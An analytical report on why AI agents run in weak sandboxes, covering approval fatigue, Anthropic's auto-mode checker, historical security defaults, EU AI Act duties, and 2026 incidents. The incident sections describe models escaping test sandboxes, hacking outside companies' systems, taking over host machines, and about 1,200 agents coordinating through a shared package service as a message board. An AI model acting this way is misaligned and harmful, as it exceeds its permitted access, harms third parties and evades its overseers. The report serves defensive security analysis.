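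At 100 requests a day, an 84% cut would save about 29 hours a year. That time is worth about $4,400 for an engineer who costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours. Operating-system rules cost almost nothing to run. A microVM would cost $170 a year for 20 runs each working day at 3.4 cents per run, the top of the range estimated from DeepSeek's densities.

Approval requests can also cause much longer delays than virtual machines. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, virtual machines added at most 1.8 seconds to startup, so avoiding a single five-second approval would more than make up for it. The agent stays stopped until someone notices the request, and a developer in a meeting might not notice for half an hour.

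The 84% figure comes from a company promoting its own feature, and other teams' projects may not work as well in the sandbox. But even a 10% cut would save about three and a half hours a year, worth around $520.

This argument applies only to people who would otherwise approve each command. Someone in bypass mode has already eliminated nearly all approval requests, so a sandbox saves them little or no time and may lose them some whenever a command fails inside it. The fastest setup on a developer's machine is usually the one with no protection, so developers who want fewer interruptions can end up with either a sandbox or bypass mode, depending on which is easier to find and less likely to break things.

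### Anthropic changes the reviewer

Anthropic responded in August 2026 by replacing the person who approves commands with a second model. In auto mode, now the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, this model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive anyway. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

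Auto mode doesn't isolate the agent. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and without a sandbox a missed command runs with all the user's rights. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attack the checker with synthetic examples. After improvements, the checker still missed 7% of them. Auto mode also removes most interruptions, so a busy developer loses one of the main reasons to turn on the sandbox.

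Saving computing can't have been the deciding factor in Anthropic's choice of defaults. Anthropic turned the checker on by default and left the sandbox off, even though the checker uses more computing than the sandbox's operating-system rules because it reads extra text for each action. The company also stopped charging subscribers for the extra use.

There are sensible reasons for that order. The checker needs no setup and is less likely to break a build. It can also stop harm that a sandbox would permit. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A sandbox that let the agent manage those pods as part of its job might not have prevented this. But a user can run both the checker and the sandbox.

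OpenClaw has been slower to change its default. Its *Permission modes* recommends a similar automatic review for coding agents. Its *Safer than YOLO* describes this review as the better fit for businesses but adds, "We are not forcing that switch yet."

### Which defaults people keep

The evidence on whether people keep default settings is mixed. Anthropic found that 62% of users had changed theirs, either by trying bypass mode or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. But in Prasakis's survey, 60% of the people who didn't use a sandbox had never considered one.

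Both findings make sense if people change the defaults that annoy them. Approval requests interrupt users dozens of times a day, while a missing sandbox goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. If that explanation is right, a sandbox that is on by default should protect most users as long as it rarely gets in their way. Most would soon turn off a sandbox that often blocked package installs, even if it were free and started instantly.

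In these cases, people accept less protection to save their own time, not computing time. Faster microVMs would do little for a developer who is tired of approving commands or can't get a web server to open in the browser. This evidence suggests that prepared environments, network rules that already allow common package sites, and fewer approval prompts would help more.

The survey and the usage data both cover developers using agents at their own computers. A company running thousands of unattended agents has no approval requests to avoid, but it pays for every gigabyte of memory, so computing cost could still affect its choice between containers and microVMs.

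OpenAI could test the role of defaults by publishing the share of Codex sessions that run with full access. Codex starts with its sandbox on and rarely needs approval for routine commands. If people remove protection because of interruptions, that share should be well below the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. If it is just as high, the cause is more likely something both products' users have in common, such as tasks that need the open internet.

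## What the 2026 containment incidents show about causes

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. If speed or cost led to the weak boundaries, the companies' accounts of what went wrong might show it.

Before releasing a model, labs run such tests to learn how well it can hack. They switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure its full ability, so safety depends more on the sandbox.

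### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. It intended the network rules to block unapproved destinations and show staff what connections a model made. Many jobs need software packages, so sandboxes could use an internal service that fetched them from the internet.

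Agents got online through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to their exercises. They also used the service as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the incident with METR, which evaluates AI models.

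Weaknesses in credentials and monitoring also contributed. Until early July, many sandboxes shared one key to the package service, and agents used the key to leave each other messages and later to take control of the service. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.

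After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared key. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. The restart looks hasty in hindsight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it to poor communication, as the leaders handling the failure didn't know how significant the message board was.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now plans to use significantly more computing for this monitoring, which adds to its running cost, but it doesn't say that it left these tests out because of cost.

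OpenAI didn't mention saving money or meeting a deadline when it explained the causes. The closest it came was saying that its network controls "balanced security and utility", given what it knew about the threat at the time. By utility it meant access to packages and web pages that some jobs needed. That is a trade-off between isolation and compatibility, and cheaper sandboxes wouldn't have changed it.

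On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every job in that research environment. It also blocked outgoing traffic, at least initially, and soon removed the package service. It has since added a second, independent layer of network controls, more monitoring and faster ways to stop a test. OpenAI says this work came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

Those delays could easily cost more than stronger sandboxes. At the $20 an hour per GPU assumed earlier for Reflection, leaving its 10,500 GPUs idle would cost about $5 million a day. MicroVMs for its 100 million rollouts would have added at most $3.4 million in total. A lab can give idle GPUs other work, and microVMs alone wouldn't have prevented this break-in. Still, a lab that foresaw delays on this scale would have had little reason to save money on isolation.

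### One testing company, several labs

The cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed all involved Irregular, a startup that tests models' hacking abilities for AI labs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also reached outside systems in one of Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, the earliest from April, and a fourth, from January, on 9 September. The sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told they had none. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the sandboxes were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one case, a malicious package that Claude published ran on 15 real systems. In another, Claude reached a company database containing several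 hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic blames a misconfiguration that neither company noticed, and says that checking the network beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped. It later conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". In its September assessment, Anthropic also puts more blame on the models, which discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Even so, it believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended.

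Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it made changes. It added a live monitor that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox, and moved its own high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. External testers must now keep sandboxes offline by default, store keys outside them and check the configuration before every test.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access, Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the Meta and Anthropic cases involved configuration errors, while OpenAI's involved an unknown software flaw.

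On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini was supposed to stay offline and attack only a fictional company, which shared its name with a real one. Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same as in the other labs' cases. Google says it worked with its testing partner to change the partner's procedures. According to Semafor, Irregular had already cut off internet access for all the models it tests, until it has a new process for containing them.

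"Misconfiguration" may oversimplify the problem. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on how to run the tests, which typically included internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. One company may therefore have considered an open network normal while the other assumed the network was closed. Closing it would have taken almost no computing power, though it could have made some tests less realistic.

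Weaker isolation can also be a deliberate choice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic says it uses outside testers because they provide independent assessments and more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and it does not list cost as a reason.

### Deadlines and scale

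Irregular has made the only direct statement about deadlines, saying that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves at least thousands of simulations. It blames the incidents on weak controls on internet access and its own failure to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real website, rather than on the deadline.

A short deadline could have left little time to read the logs, especially since the runs behind Anthropic's four cases each took about 10 to 34 hours. But even a two-day deadline leaves time for an automatic check of whether a sandbox can reach the internet, which takes seconds.

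The number of runs made the failures harder to spot. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one affected run. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

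Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to Claude's behaviour in the incidents.

OpenAI similarly reports that the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Impossible tasks also seem to have encouraged the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

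Pressure to train quickly can make a sandbox more likely to fail even when no one chooses a weaker one, because a model that has learned to cheat or faces an impossible task is more likely to test the sandbox's limits.

### Sorting the causes

| | Compute boundary | Network | Credentials | Monitoring | Cost or haste blamed for weak isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Failed, but agents were already online | Package service had unknown flaws | Sandboxes shared a key; Hugging Face users had exposed theirs | Staff saw warnings but missed their significance | No |
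| Anthropic's four cases | Not named as a cause | Left open | Some victims had weak passwords | No live monitoring | No |
| Meta | Not named as a cause | Left open | Not named as a cause | Not named as a cause | No |
| Google | Not named as a cause | Left open | Some keys were public | Labs learned of the problem about two months later | No |

In every case, the model reached outsiders through a gap in the network controls. At Irregular, a stronger compute boundary would have made no difference, because the network was already open. These cases point to misconfiguration much more than to running costs as the cause, although the disagreement over how to run the tests also played a part.

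The order of events at OpenAI suggests that the compute boundary mattered less than the network controls there too. Agents were already online on 8 July, the day before one took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. Even then, the network controls blocked that agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and it got online only through the package service.

The compute boundary mattered more on 19 July, after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. A publicly known kernel flaw let agents take over a machine running the package service, and from there they spread through part of OpenAI's research systems. Patching the flaw promptly or using a separate kernel might have limited the damage. As with the kernel crashes at DeepSeek, the company running the agents bore the harm.

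OpenAI's new microVM rule therefore mainly addresses the damage inside the company, while its network changes address the route to Hugging Face. The microVM rule also has limits. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays an August finding that an ordinary virtual machine failed to contain a cyber-capable model because the virtual machine exposed too much code to attack.

Moving from containers to virtual machines adds less protection than a team might assume, unless the virtual machine is minimal and promptly patched. In the earlier example, a $200,000 sandbox was worth buying because it cut the yearly chance of a $50 million breach by two percentage points. If it cut the chance by only 0.3 points, it would save an expected $150,000 a year and would not be worth buying, even for a company that bore the whole loss. Spending the money on network controls might then do more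 good.

The incidents also show how a team can underestimate what it has to lose. Anthropic kept these tests away from its customer data and sensitive systems, and notes that a test containing only fictional companies can appear low-risk. The main danger was to outsiders. Of the three organisations affected in the first group of cases, the two that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusion. The incidents fit the theory that deployers spend too little when other people bear the loss, but they could equally have resulted from an honest mistake about what the models could do.

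### What the case reports leave out

That these accounts don't mention cost is only weak evidence that it played no part. The companies wrote the accounts, and a company that expects lawsuits or investigations has good reason not to volunteer that it saved money on isolation. Meta also had an interest in blaming its contractor.

Outside investigators haven't filled this gap. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the start of the METR and Redwood report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied how the models behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and weren't trying to establish why OpenAI had chosen containers and a shared package service months earlier.

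The cases are also not fully independent. Irregular traces all the disclosures involving its tests to one issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved different scenarios, but agrees that Irregular built the tests in all four. Treating the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases as separate evidence that networks are the weak point would give one contractor's mistake too much weight.

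Case reports include only failures that someone finds and discloses. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in July and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Few companies could afford such a search. A company that chose a weak sandbox to save money may also have spent less on monitoring, so the failures most relevant to the cost explanation could be the least likely to be discovered.

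Case reports also omit deployments that had no incidents. Suppose 10,000 companies run agents in containers and 20 have a breach, while 1,000 use microVMs and 4 do. The case reports would describe five times as many container breaches as microVM breaches, even though the breach rate for containers was half as high (0.2% versus 0.4%). The microVM rate might be higher because those companies ran riskier jobs, but case reports alone couldn't show that.

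The known incidents also come from an unusual setting, in which wealthy labs told powerful models to hack and switched off some of their safeguards. An ordinary company runs less dangerous tasks but may have a much smaller security budget. Cost could therefore affect its choice of sandbox more than it affected any of these labs' choices.

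## Earlier cases in which cost or defaults decided security

Earlier changes in computing are better evidence than incident reports of what would make a company choose different security protections, because incident reports only explain failures. In several cases, a supplier changed the speed penalty, price or default setting of a protection, and someone recorded how people responded. None of these was a controlled experiment, and other things usually changed at the same time.

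### The Meltdown and Spectre fixes

Spectre attacks, which Cloudflare had to defend against, and the related Meltdown attack exploit how processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. Researchers discovered both in late 2017. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on existing Intel processors. Spectre attacks train the processor to make wrong predictions inside the kernel or another program, so that the victim's code leaves revealing traces in the processor's cache.

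The fix for Meltdown hides the kernel's memory from programs, so the processor must change its map of memory on every system call. The fixes for Spectre block some of the processor's predictions, or clear its prediction history when it switches between programs. Most of these fixes add a little work each time a program crosses a security boundary.

In *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek measured the resulting slowdown on eight Intel and AMD processors dating from 2014 to 2021. They ran each test with Linux's default fixes, then switched the fixes off one by one. The results below come from Behrens's thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), which includes the study.

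| Workload | Slowdown on older Intel processors | Slowdown on the newest |
|---|---|---|
| Constant system calls | Over 30% | Under 3% |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | 15–25% | 15–25% |
| Programs inside a virtual machine | Within 3%, too small to separate from noise | The same |
| Heavy calculation with few system calls | Negligible | Negligible |

System calls became faster mainly because newer processors don't have the Meltdown flaw and so don't need the fix. JavaScript didn't benefit, because even the newest processors remained vulnerable to the attacks that matter for it. A company that replaced its servers on schedule would have avoided most of the system-call slowdown without making any decision about security.

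Linux's developers left out some of the protections that slow systems the most. On some Intel processors, fully blocking one family of attacks requires turning off hyper-threading. Linux leaves it on by default because, Behrens explains, the risk seemed acceptable given the performance difference. Amazon turned it off for Lambda, where a leak could expose one customer's data to another, so both choices could be sensible.

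Another fix slowed programs so much that Linux applied it only to those that requested it or used seccomp, the system-call filter. Firefox ran more slowly because it uses seccomp to sandbox itself. In January 2022, Linux 5.16 stopped applying the fix to seccomp programs automatically. This reduced the slowdown from sandboxing, but sandboxed programs lost the protection unless they requested it.

Cloud providers had a similar problem with attacks between neighbouring virtual machines. The abstract of *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, explains that a complete fix would have to clear several of the processor's buffers very often and pause neighbouring cores. It describes the resulting slowdown as unacceptable in realistic conditions.

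Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, reports that older fixes remained the most popular even though newer proposals tended to protect better and slow machines less. Speed therefore doesn't fully explain operators' choices. Habit and the effort of switching seem to matter to specialists too.

### Intel and Canonical drop a graphics protection

In June 2025, news outlets reported that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, planned to leave some Spectre protections out of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use Intel graphics chips for general computation. Canonical expected a performance gain of up to 20%, although PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* points out that games were unlikely to benefit. Intel's own downloadable builds already lacked the protections, according to Slashdot's *Ubuntu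 To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*.

*Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes the reasons that the two companies' security teams agreed on. The kernel already protected against Spectre, and anyone running a modified kernel without that protection would see a warning, so the teams concluded that the extra layer no longer improved security enough "to justify the current performance tradeoff". Schneier agreed. LinuxSecurity was more cautious because the change removed a layer of defence, even if a redundant one.

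Speed clearly motivated this decision, but so did a judgment that the protection prevented almost nothing. In the earlier inequality, Δp was close to zero, so even a small overhead was too much. Removing a second set of rules from inside a well-configured microVM would be a similar choice, but replacing the microVM with a container would not. The argument also depends on the remaining layer working, and Anthropic's tests in 2026 showed how easily a company can be wrong about that.

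In each of these cases, a supplier's engineers measured the slowdown and made the security decision for everyone downstream. Most users of Linux or Firefox never weighed the risk against the speed themselves.

### Amazon's storage defaults

Amazon S3 stores customers' files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets have always been private by default, but many customers opened theirs to the whole internet by getting the permissions wrong. In 2018, AWS added Block Public Access, a free setting that overrides those permissions. It was on by default for buckets that customers created through the S3 website. In April 2023, AWS also turned it on by default for new buckets created in any other way, such as by a script. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states that existing buckets would not change.

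Datadog, a company that monitors cloud systems, has published figures from its customers' accounts. In Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), 2% of buckets were public and 36% of organisations using S3 had at least one. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers a larger sample:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets with a public access block | 73% | 79% |
| Buckets that were public | 1.5% | 1.48% |

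Adoption of the block rose by six percentage points from 2023 to 2024, but the share of buckets that were public hardly changed. A blocked bucket can't be public, so all the public buckets were among the unblocked ones, which fell from 27% to 21% of the total. The public share of unblocked buckets therefore rose from about 5.6% to 7%. The block mostly reached buckets that weren't exposed anyway and left old exposures in place. It may have prevented future accidents, but these figures don't measure that. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that adoption then levelled off and leaks continued.

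Some buckets are public on purpose, for instance because they hold images for a website. CIO Dive reports that the security company Tenable scanned public cloud storage in 2024 and 2025 and found sensitive data in nearly one bucket in ten.

Publicity and better tools may have improved bucket security before any default changed. *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of exposed buckets, found a dip in vulnerable buckets in 2017–2018. AWS had just launched a service that looks for sensitive data in public buckets and had published several articles on S3 security.

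The default seems to have worked better on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the share of storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in the year after Microsoft began blocking public access on new accounts. Datadog credits the default, but some customers probably closed old containers as well. A default for new accounts can lower the share only by adding private containers, and the total number of containers would have had to nearly double within a year to explain the whole drop.

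Another Amazon setting shows more clearly that people leave free protection unused. Servers on AWS can request temporary credentials from an internal service, and attackers have tricked web applications into fetching those credentials for them. AWS released a safer version of the service in 2019 but let servers keep using the old version. In Datadog's 2022 data, 93% of servers still allowed that version.

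AWS then required the safer version by default in a popular server image, and later let customers make it the default for a whole region. By September 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Only 32% of all servers enforced it, although 70% had used the safer version exclusively for two weeks. At least 38% of servers could therefore probably have enforced it without breaking anything, and neither running cost nor compatibility explains why those customers had not done so.

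### Microsoft's multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft tried to get the organisations using its login service to adopt multi-factor login, first by promoting it, then by making it free, and finally by turning it on for them. The figures in the table come from Microsoft's internal data.

| Period | What changed | Users with multi-factor login at the end |
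|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 | Promotion and paid features | 0.7% |
| 2018–2019 | Free for every customer | 1.8% |
| From 2019 | On by default for new customers; the pandemic | Over 25% |
| From 2022 | On by default for many existing customers | Just over 37% by November 2023 |

This case comes closer than the others to a test of price alone. Making the feature free more than doubled its use, but so few had used it before that the gain was only 1.1 percentage points. Administrators still had to set it up and persuade colleagues to use it. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) gives a higher figure of about 9%, but this is Microsoft's most optimistic measure, which counts everyone who had ever used a second factor.

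The pandemic makes the next rise harder to interpret, because it gave organisations new reasons to secure remote logins. Microsoft reports that its default accounted for more than half of all multi-factor authentication use in 2023, or more than 18 of the 37 percentage points. Some of those organisations would have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway, but the default probably increased adoption far more than the price cut did.

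More than 80% of Microsoft's new customers left the default on, as did more than 94% of the existing customers who received it. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explains that Microsoft started with existing customers that had never changed their security settings and weren't using older email programs that can't handle a second factor. These customers were the least likely to object, so the share would probably have been lower if everyone had received the default.

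Organisations with the default on had 80% fewer compromised accounts than those without it. The default also blocked older login methods, which contributed to the difference. Small organisations without IT staff were more likely to have the default on, and according to Weinert they tend to suffer the most break-ins, so the comparison may understate the benefit. In a Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) found that more than 99.99% of accounts with multi-factor login stayed secure during the study period.

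People may accept a protection that they wouldn't choose. *DuoLungo* (2026) surveyed 57 people whose school required multi-factor login. About 77% agreed that it made their accounts more secure, but 70% said it hadn't motivated them to use multi-factor login elsewhere.

Microsoft's practice also fell short of its rules. After the hacking group Midnight Blizzard attacked the company, Microsoft (2024) reported that it had begun enforcing multi-factor login automatically instead of relying on a policy that required it.

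### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. To offer it, the site needs a certificate from a recognised authority. Certificates used to cost money, and site owners had to request, install and renew them by hand. In December 2015, a nonprofit authority called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free through software that automates these steps.

About 39.5% of page loads used encryption at that point, and 46% did by August 2016, according to eWeek. The share reached 58% in June 2017 and 81% about two and a half years later, according to a Let's Encrypt statement in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*. By then Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites on about $3.35 million a year, or less than two cents per site.

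Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed most of the work of getting them at the same time, so we can't tell from the rise in HTTPS use which mattered more. Let's Encrypt (2017) emphasises the work, saying it could never have served so many sites if certificates had always required manual steps. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of Let's Encrypt's first year, treats technical complexity and cost as separate barriers.

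In January 2017, Chrome also began marking pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers without encryption. It extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. The use of encryption grew fastest between August 2016 and June 2017, at about 14 percentage points a year, and the first warnings appeared in the middle of that period. The warnings may have helped, but free certificates were also spreading quickly in the same months.

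Most sites that still lack HTTPS are private, such as pages on a company's internal network. Making certificates free doesn't make them easy to get for these sites. Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026* explains that the process remains complicated because the same private name can refer to different machines on different networks.

### Whether agent platforms meet the same conditions

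Multi-factor login worked as a default partly because it rarely interrupted users, who mostly need the second factor when they sign in from a new device or app. AWS similarly judged that most applications don't need public buckets. The operating-system rules in coding agents cause little slowdown, but they are more likely to interfere with the agents' work, because agents constantly install packages, start web servers and contact new sites.

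When Microsoft introduced a later set of login policies, it ran them for up to 90 days in a mode that only recorded what they would have blocked. The same approach would suit agents well. An agent's maker could run a sandbox in this mode, then turn it on first for projects where it would have blocked little or nothing.

Microsoft and AWS could each change a setting for millions of customers at once. Anthropic and OpenAI can do the same for their own agents, but their users can leave more easily. An annoyed developer can install a rival agent in minutes, while a company can't easily move all its email and logins away from Microsoft. This gives a vendor some reason not to be the first to tighten its defaults, though OpenAI turned Codex's sandbox on by default anyway. In company clusters, AWS is in a stronger position. But because of the limits on Nitro Sandboxes, turning them on for everyone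 would disrupt many more customers than the S3 change did.

Warnings work differently for agents than for websites. Chrome shows its "Not secure" label to a website's visitors, who might be harmed and might leave, so an owner who ignores the problem can lose business. But a company's clients can't see whether its agents run in a sandbox. A warning in the developer's terminal reaches only the person who turned the sandbox off, who may bear little of any resulting loss.

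Sandboxes for developers' own machines can hardly get cheaper. The microVM sandboxes that Prasakis compared were free, yet only 38% of the agent users in that survey had a sandbox. This resembles the low uptake of multi-factor login just after Microsoft made it free, and suggests that a further price cut would do little to increase use. Large fleets are more like the Linux case, because their engineers measure the overhead and choose for everyone. A microVM with less overhead could well change their decision.

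### When a strict default backfires

A common objection to strict defaults is that they annoy people into turning protection off. Datadog suspected that teams on AWS who run into too many "access denied" errors may write looser permissions to get on with their work. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on secure defaults, cites a study in which even users with good security habits chose insecure options when a choice interrupted their work. Other studies in the review found that some or most people never change default settings, but owners of home and office wireless networks often do.

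A strict default can protect more users than an optional setting, even if many switch it off. Suppose 10% of developers would turn on a sandbox themselves. If it were on by default and half of all developers switched it off, five times as many would be protected. A milder default might prevent even more harm. If the strict sandbox prevents 90% of the harm but only half of users keep it, it prevents 45% overall. If a milder one prevents 60% and 95% of users keep it, it prevents 57%.

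The objection is most serious when turning off one protection also removes others. A customer who needs a public bucket can unblock that bucket and leave the rest alone. Microsoft lets administrators exempt particular users from its login policies. Only a few hundred of the first 60,000 or so new customers opted out of Microsoft's default, mostly to use its more flexible controls. Codex's `--yolo` flag removes both the sandbox and the approvals, so a developer who uses it because one website was blocked has less protection than approvals alone would have given.

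Organisations tend to keep weak defaults too, so a provider's choice to leave protection off affects their security. Azure's AI services come with long-lived keys, which never expire and which thieves can resell. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using those services leave the keys available. On Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, only 17% use such keys. The figures measure slightly different things, since a key can be available without being used, but the gap is very large.

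Google held back its strictest HTTPS default until most of the web supported encryption. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without encryption. In 2015, 55–70% of page visits in Chrome were unencrypted, so such a rule would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have learned to click through the warnings. By 2020 that share had fallen to 1–5%. Agent makers could likewise get common package sites and build tools working inside the sandbox before making it hard to leave.

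## Law, liability, insurance and standards

Microsoft, AWS and Google chose to tighten their defaults. Lawmakers, courts and insurers can push reluctant companies to do the same, either by making them pay more after a breach or by penalising weak isolation before one happens.

In the earlier example, a company bears a tenth of a $50 million loss, so a sandbox that costs $200,000 a year saves it only $100,000 a year. A penalty would change the company's decision if the sandbox reduced its expected penalties by more than $100,000 a year. The sandbox cuts the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points, so a fine that follows a breach would have to exceed $5 million, or $20 million if the authorities caught one breach in four. A fine for having no sandbox could be much smaller, because an inspector could impose it before any breach. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of inspection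 each year, a fine of more than $1 million would be enough.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation. Liability makes use of what a company knows about its own risks, but it works badly when the company couldn't pay for the harm or its victims are unlikely to sue. A company that deploys AI agents knows better than any regulator what those agents can reach, but victims may never learn who harmed them, or even that they were harmed.

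### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and give their models adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, said in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that the Commission can demand information, test models, fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's sale in Europe.

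OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Its security chapter, found in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closer than most rules to requiring a sandbox. Signatories must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. The listed method is "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation".

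The clause sets no minimum strength, so a lab could argue that an ordinary container counts as code execution isolation. It also has the narrow purpose of protecting the weights. A sandbox could do that and still let an agent attack a third party's server, as happened in 2026.

The code also suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days to assess most of the large-scale risks it covers, and it requires signatories to give outside testers adequate time. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing. A round may be only part of a full assessment, but the gap is wide enough that a regulator could ask about it.

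The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. These reports could show whether cost or deadlines contributed, although the public may never see them.

These rules apply to few of the teams that choose sandboxes. The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 model providers. A bank that runs a coding agent in a container has no duties under that chapter. The European Commission has said existing definitions can cover agents, but called its regulatory thinking about them preliminary.

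Enforcement also needs staff. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The code's lead drafters had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit.

### Whether the Act covers research tests

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since labs necessarily run their most demanding tests before release.

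The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. The code's signatories accepted similar wording, which expressly includes development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites interviews by Euronews.

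An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a lab faces no penalty under the Act for a weak test sandbox until an escape affects that market.

The threat of a fine could still be large enough to matter. A lab with $40 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1.2 billion. If it expected a fine of a tenth of that after an escape, reducing the yearly chance of an escape by two percentage points would be worth $2.4 million a year in avoided fines alone. A lab whose lawyers agree with Scannell would put the figure much lower.

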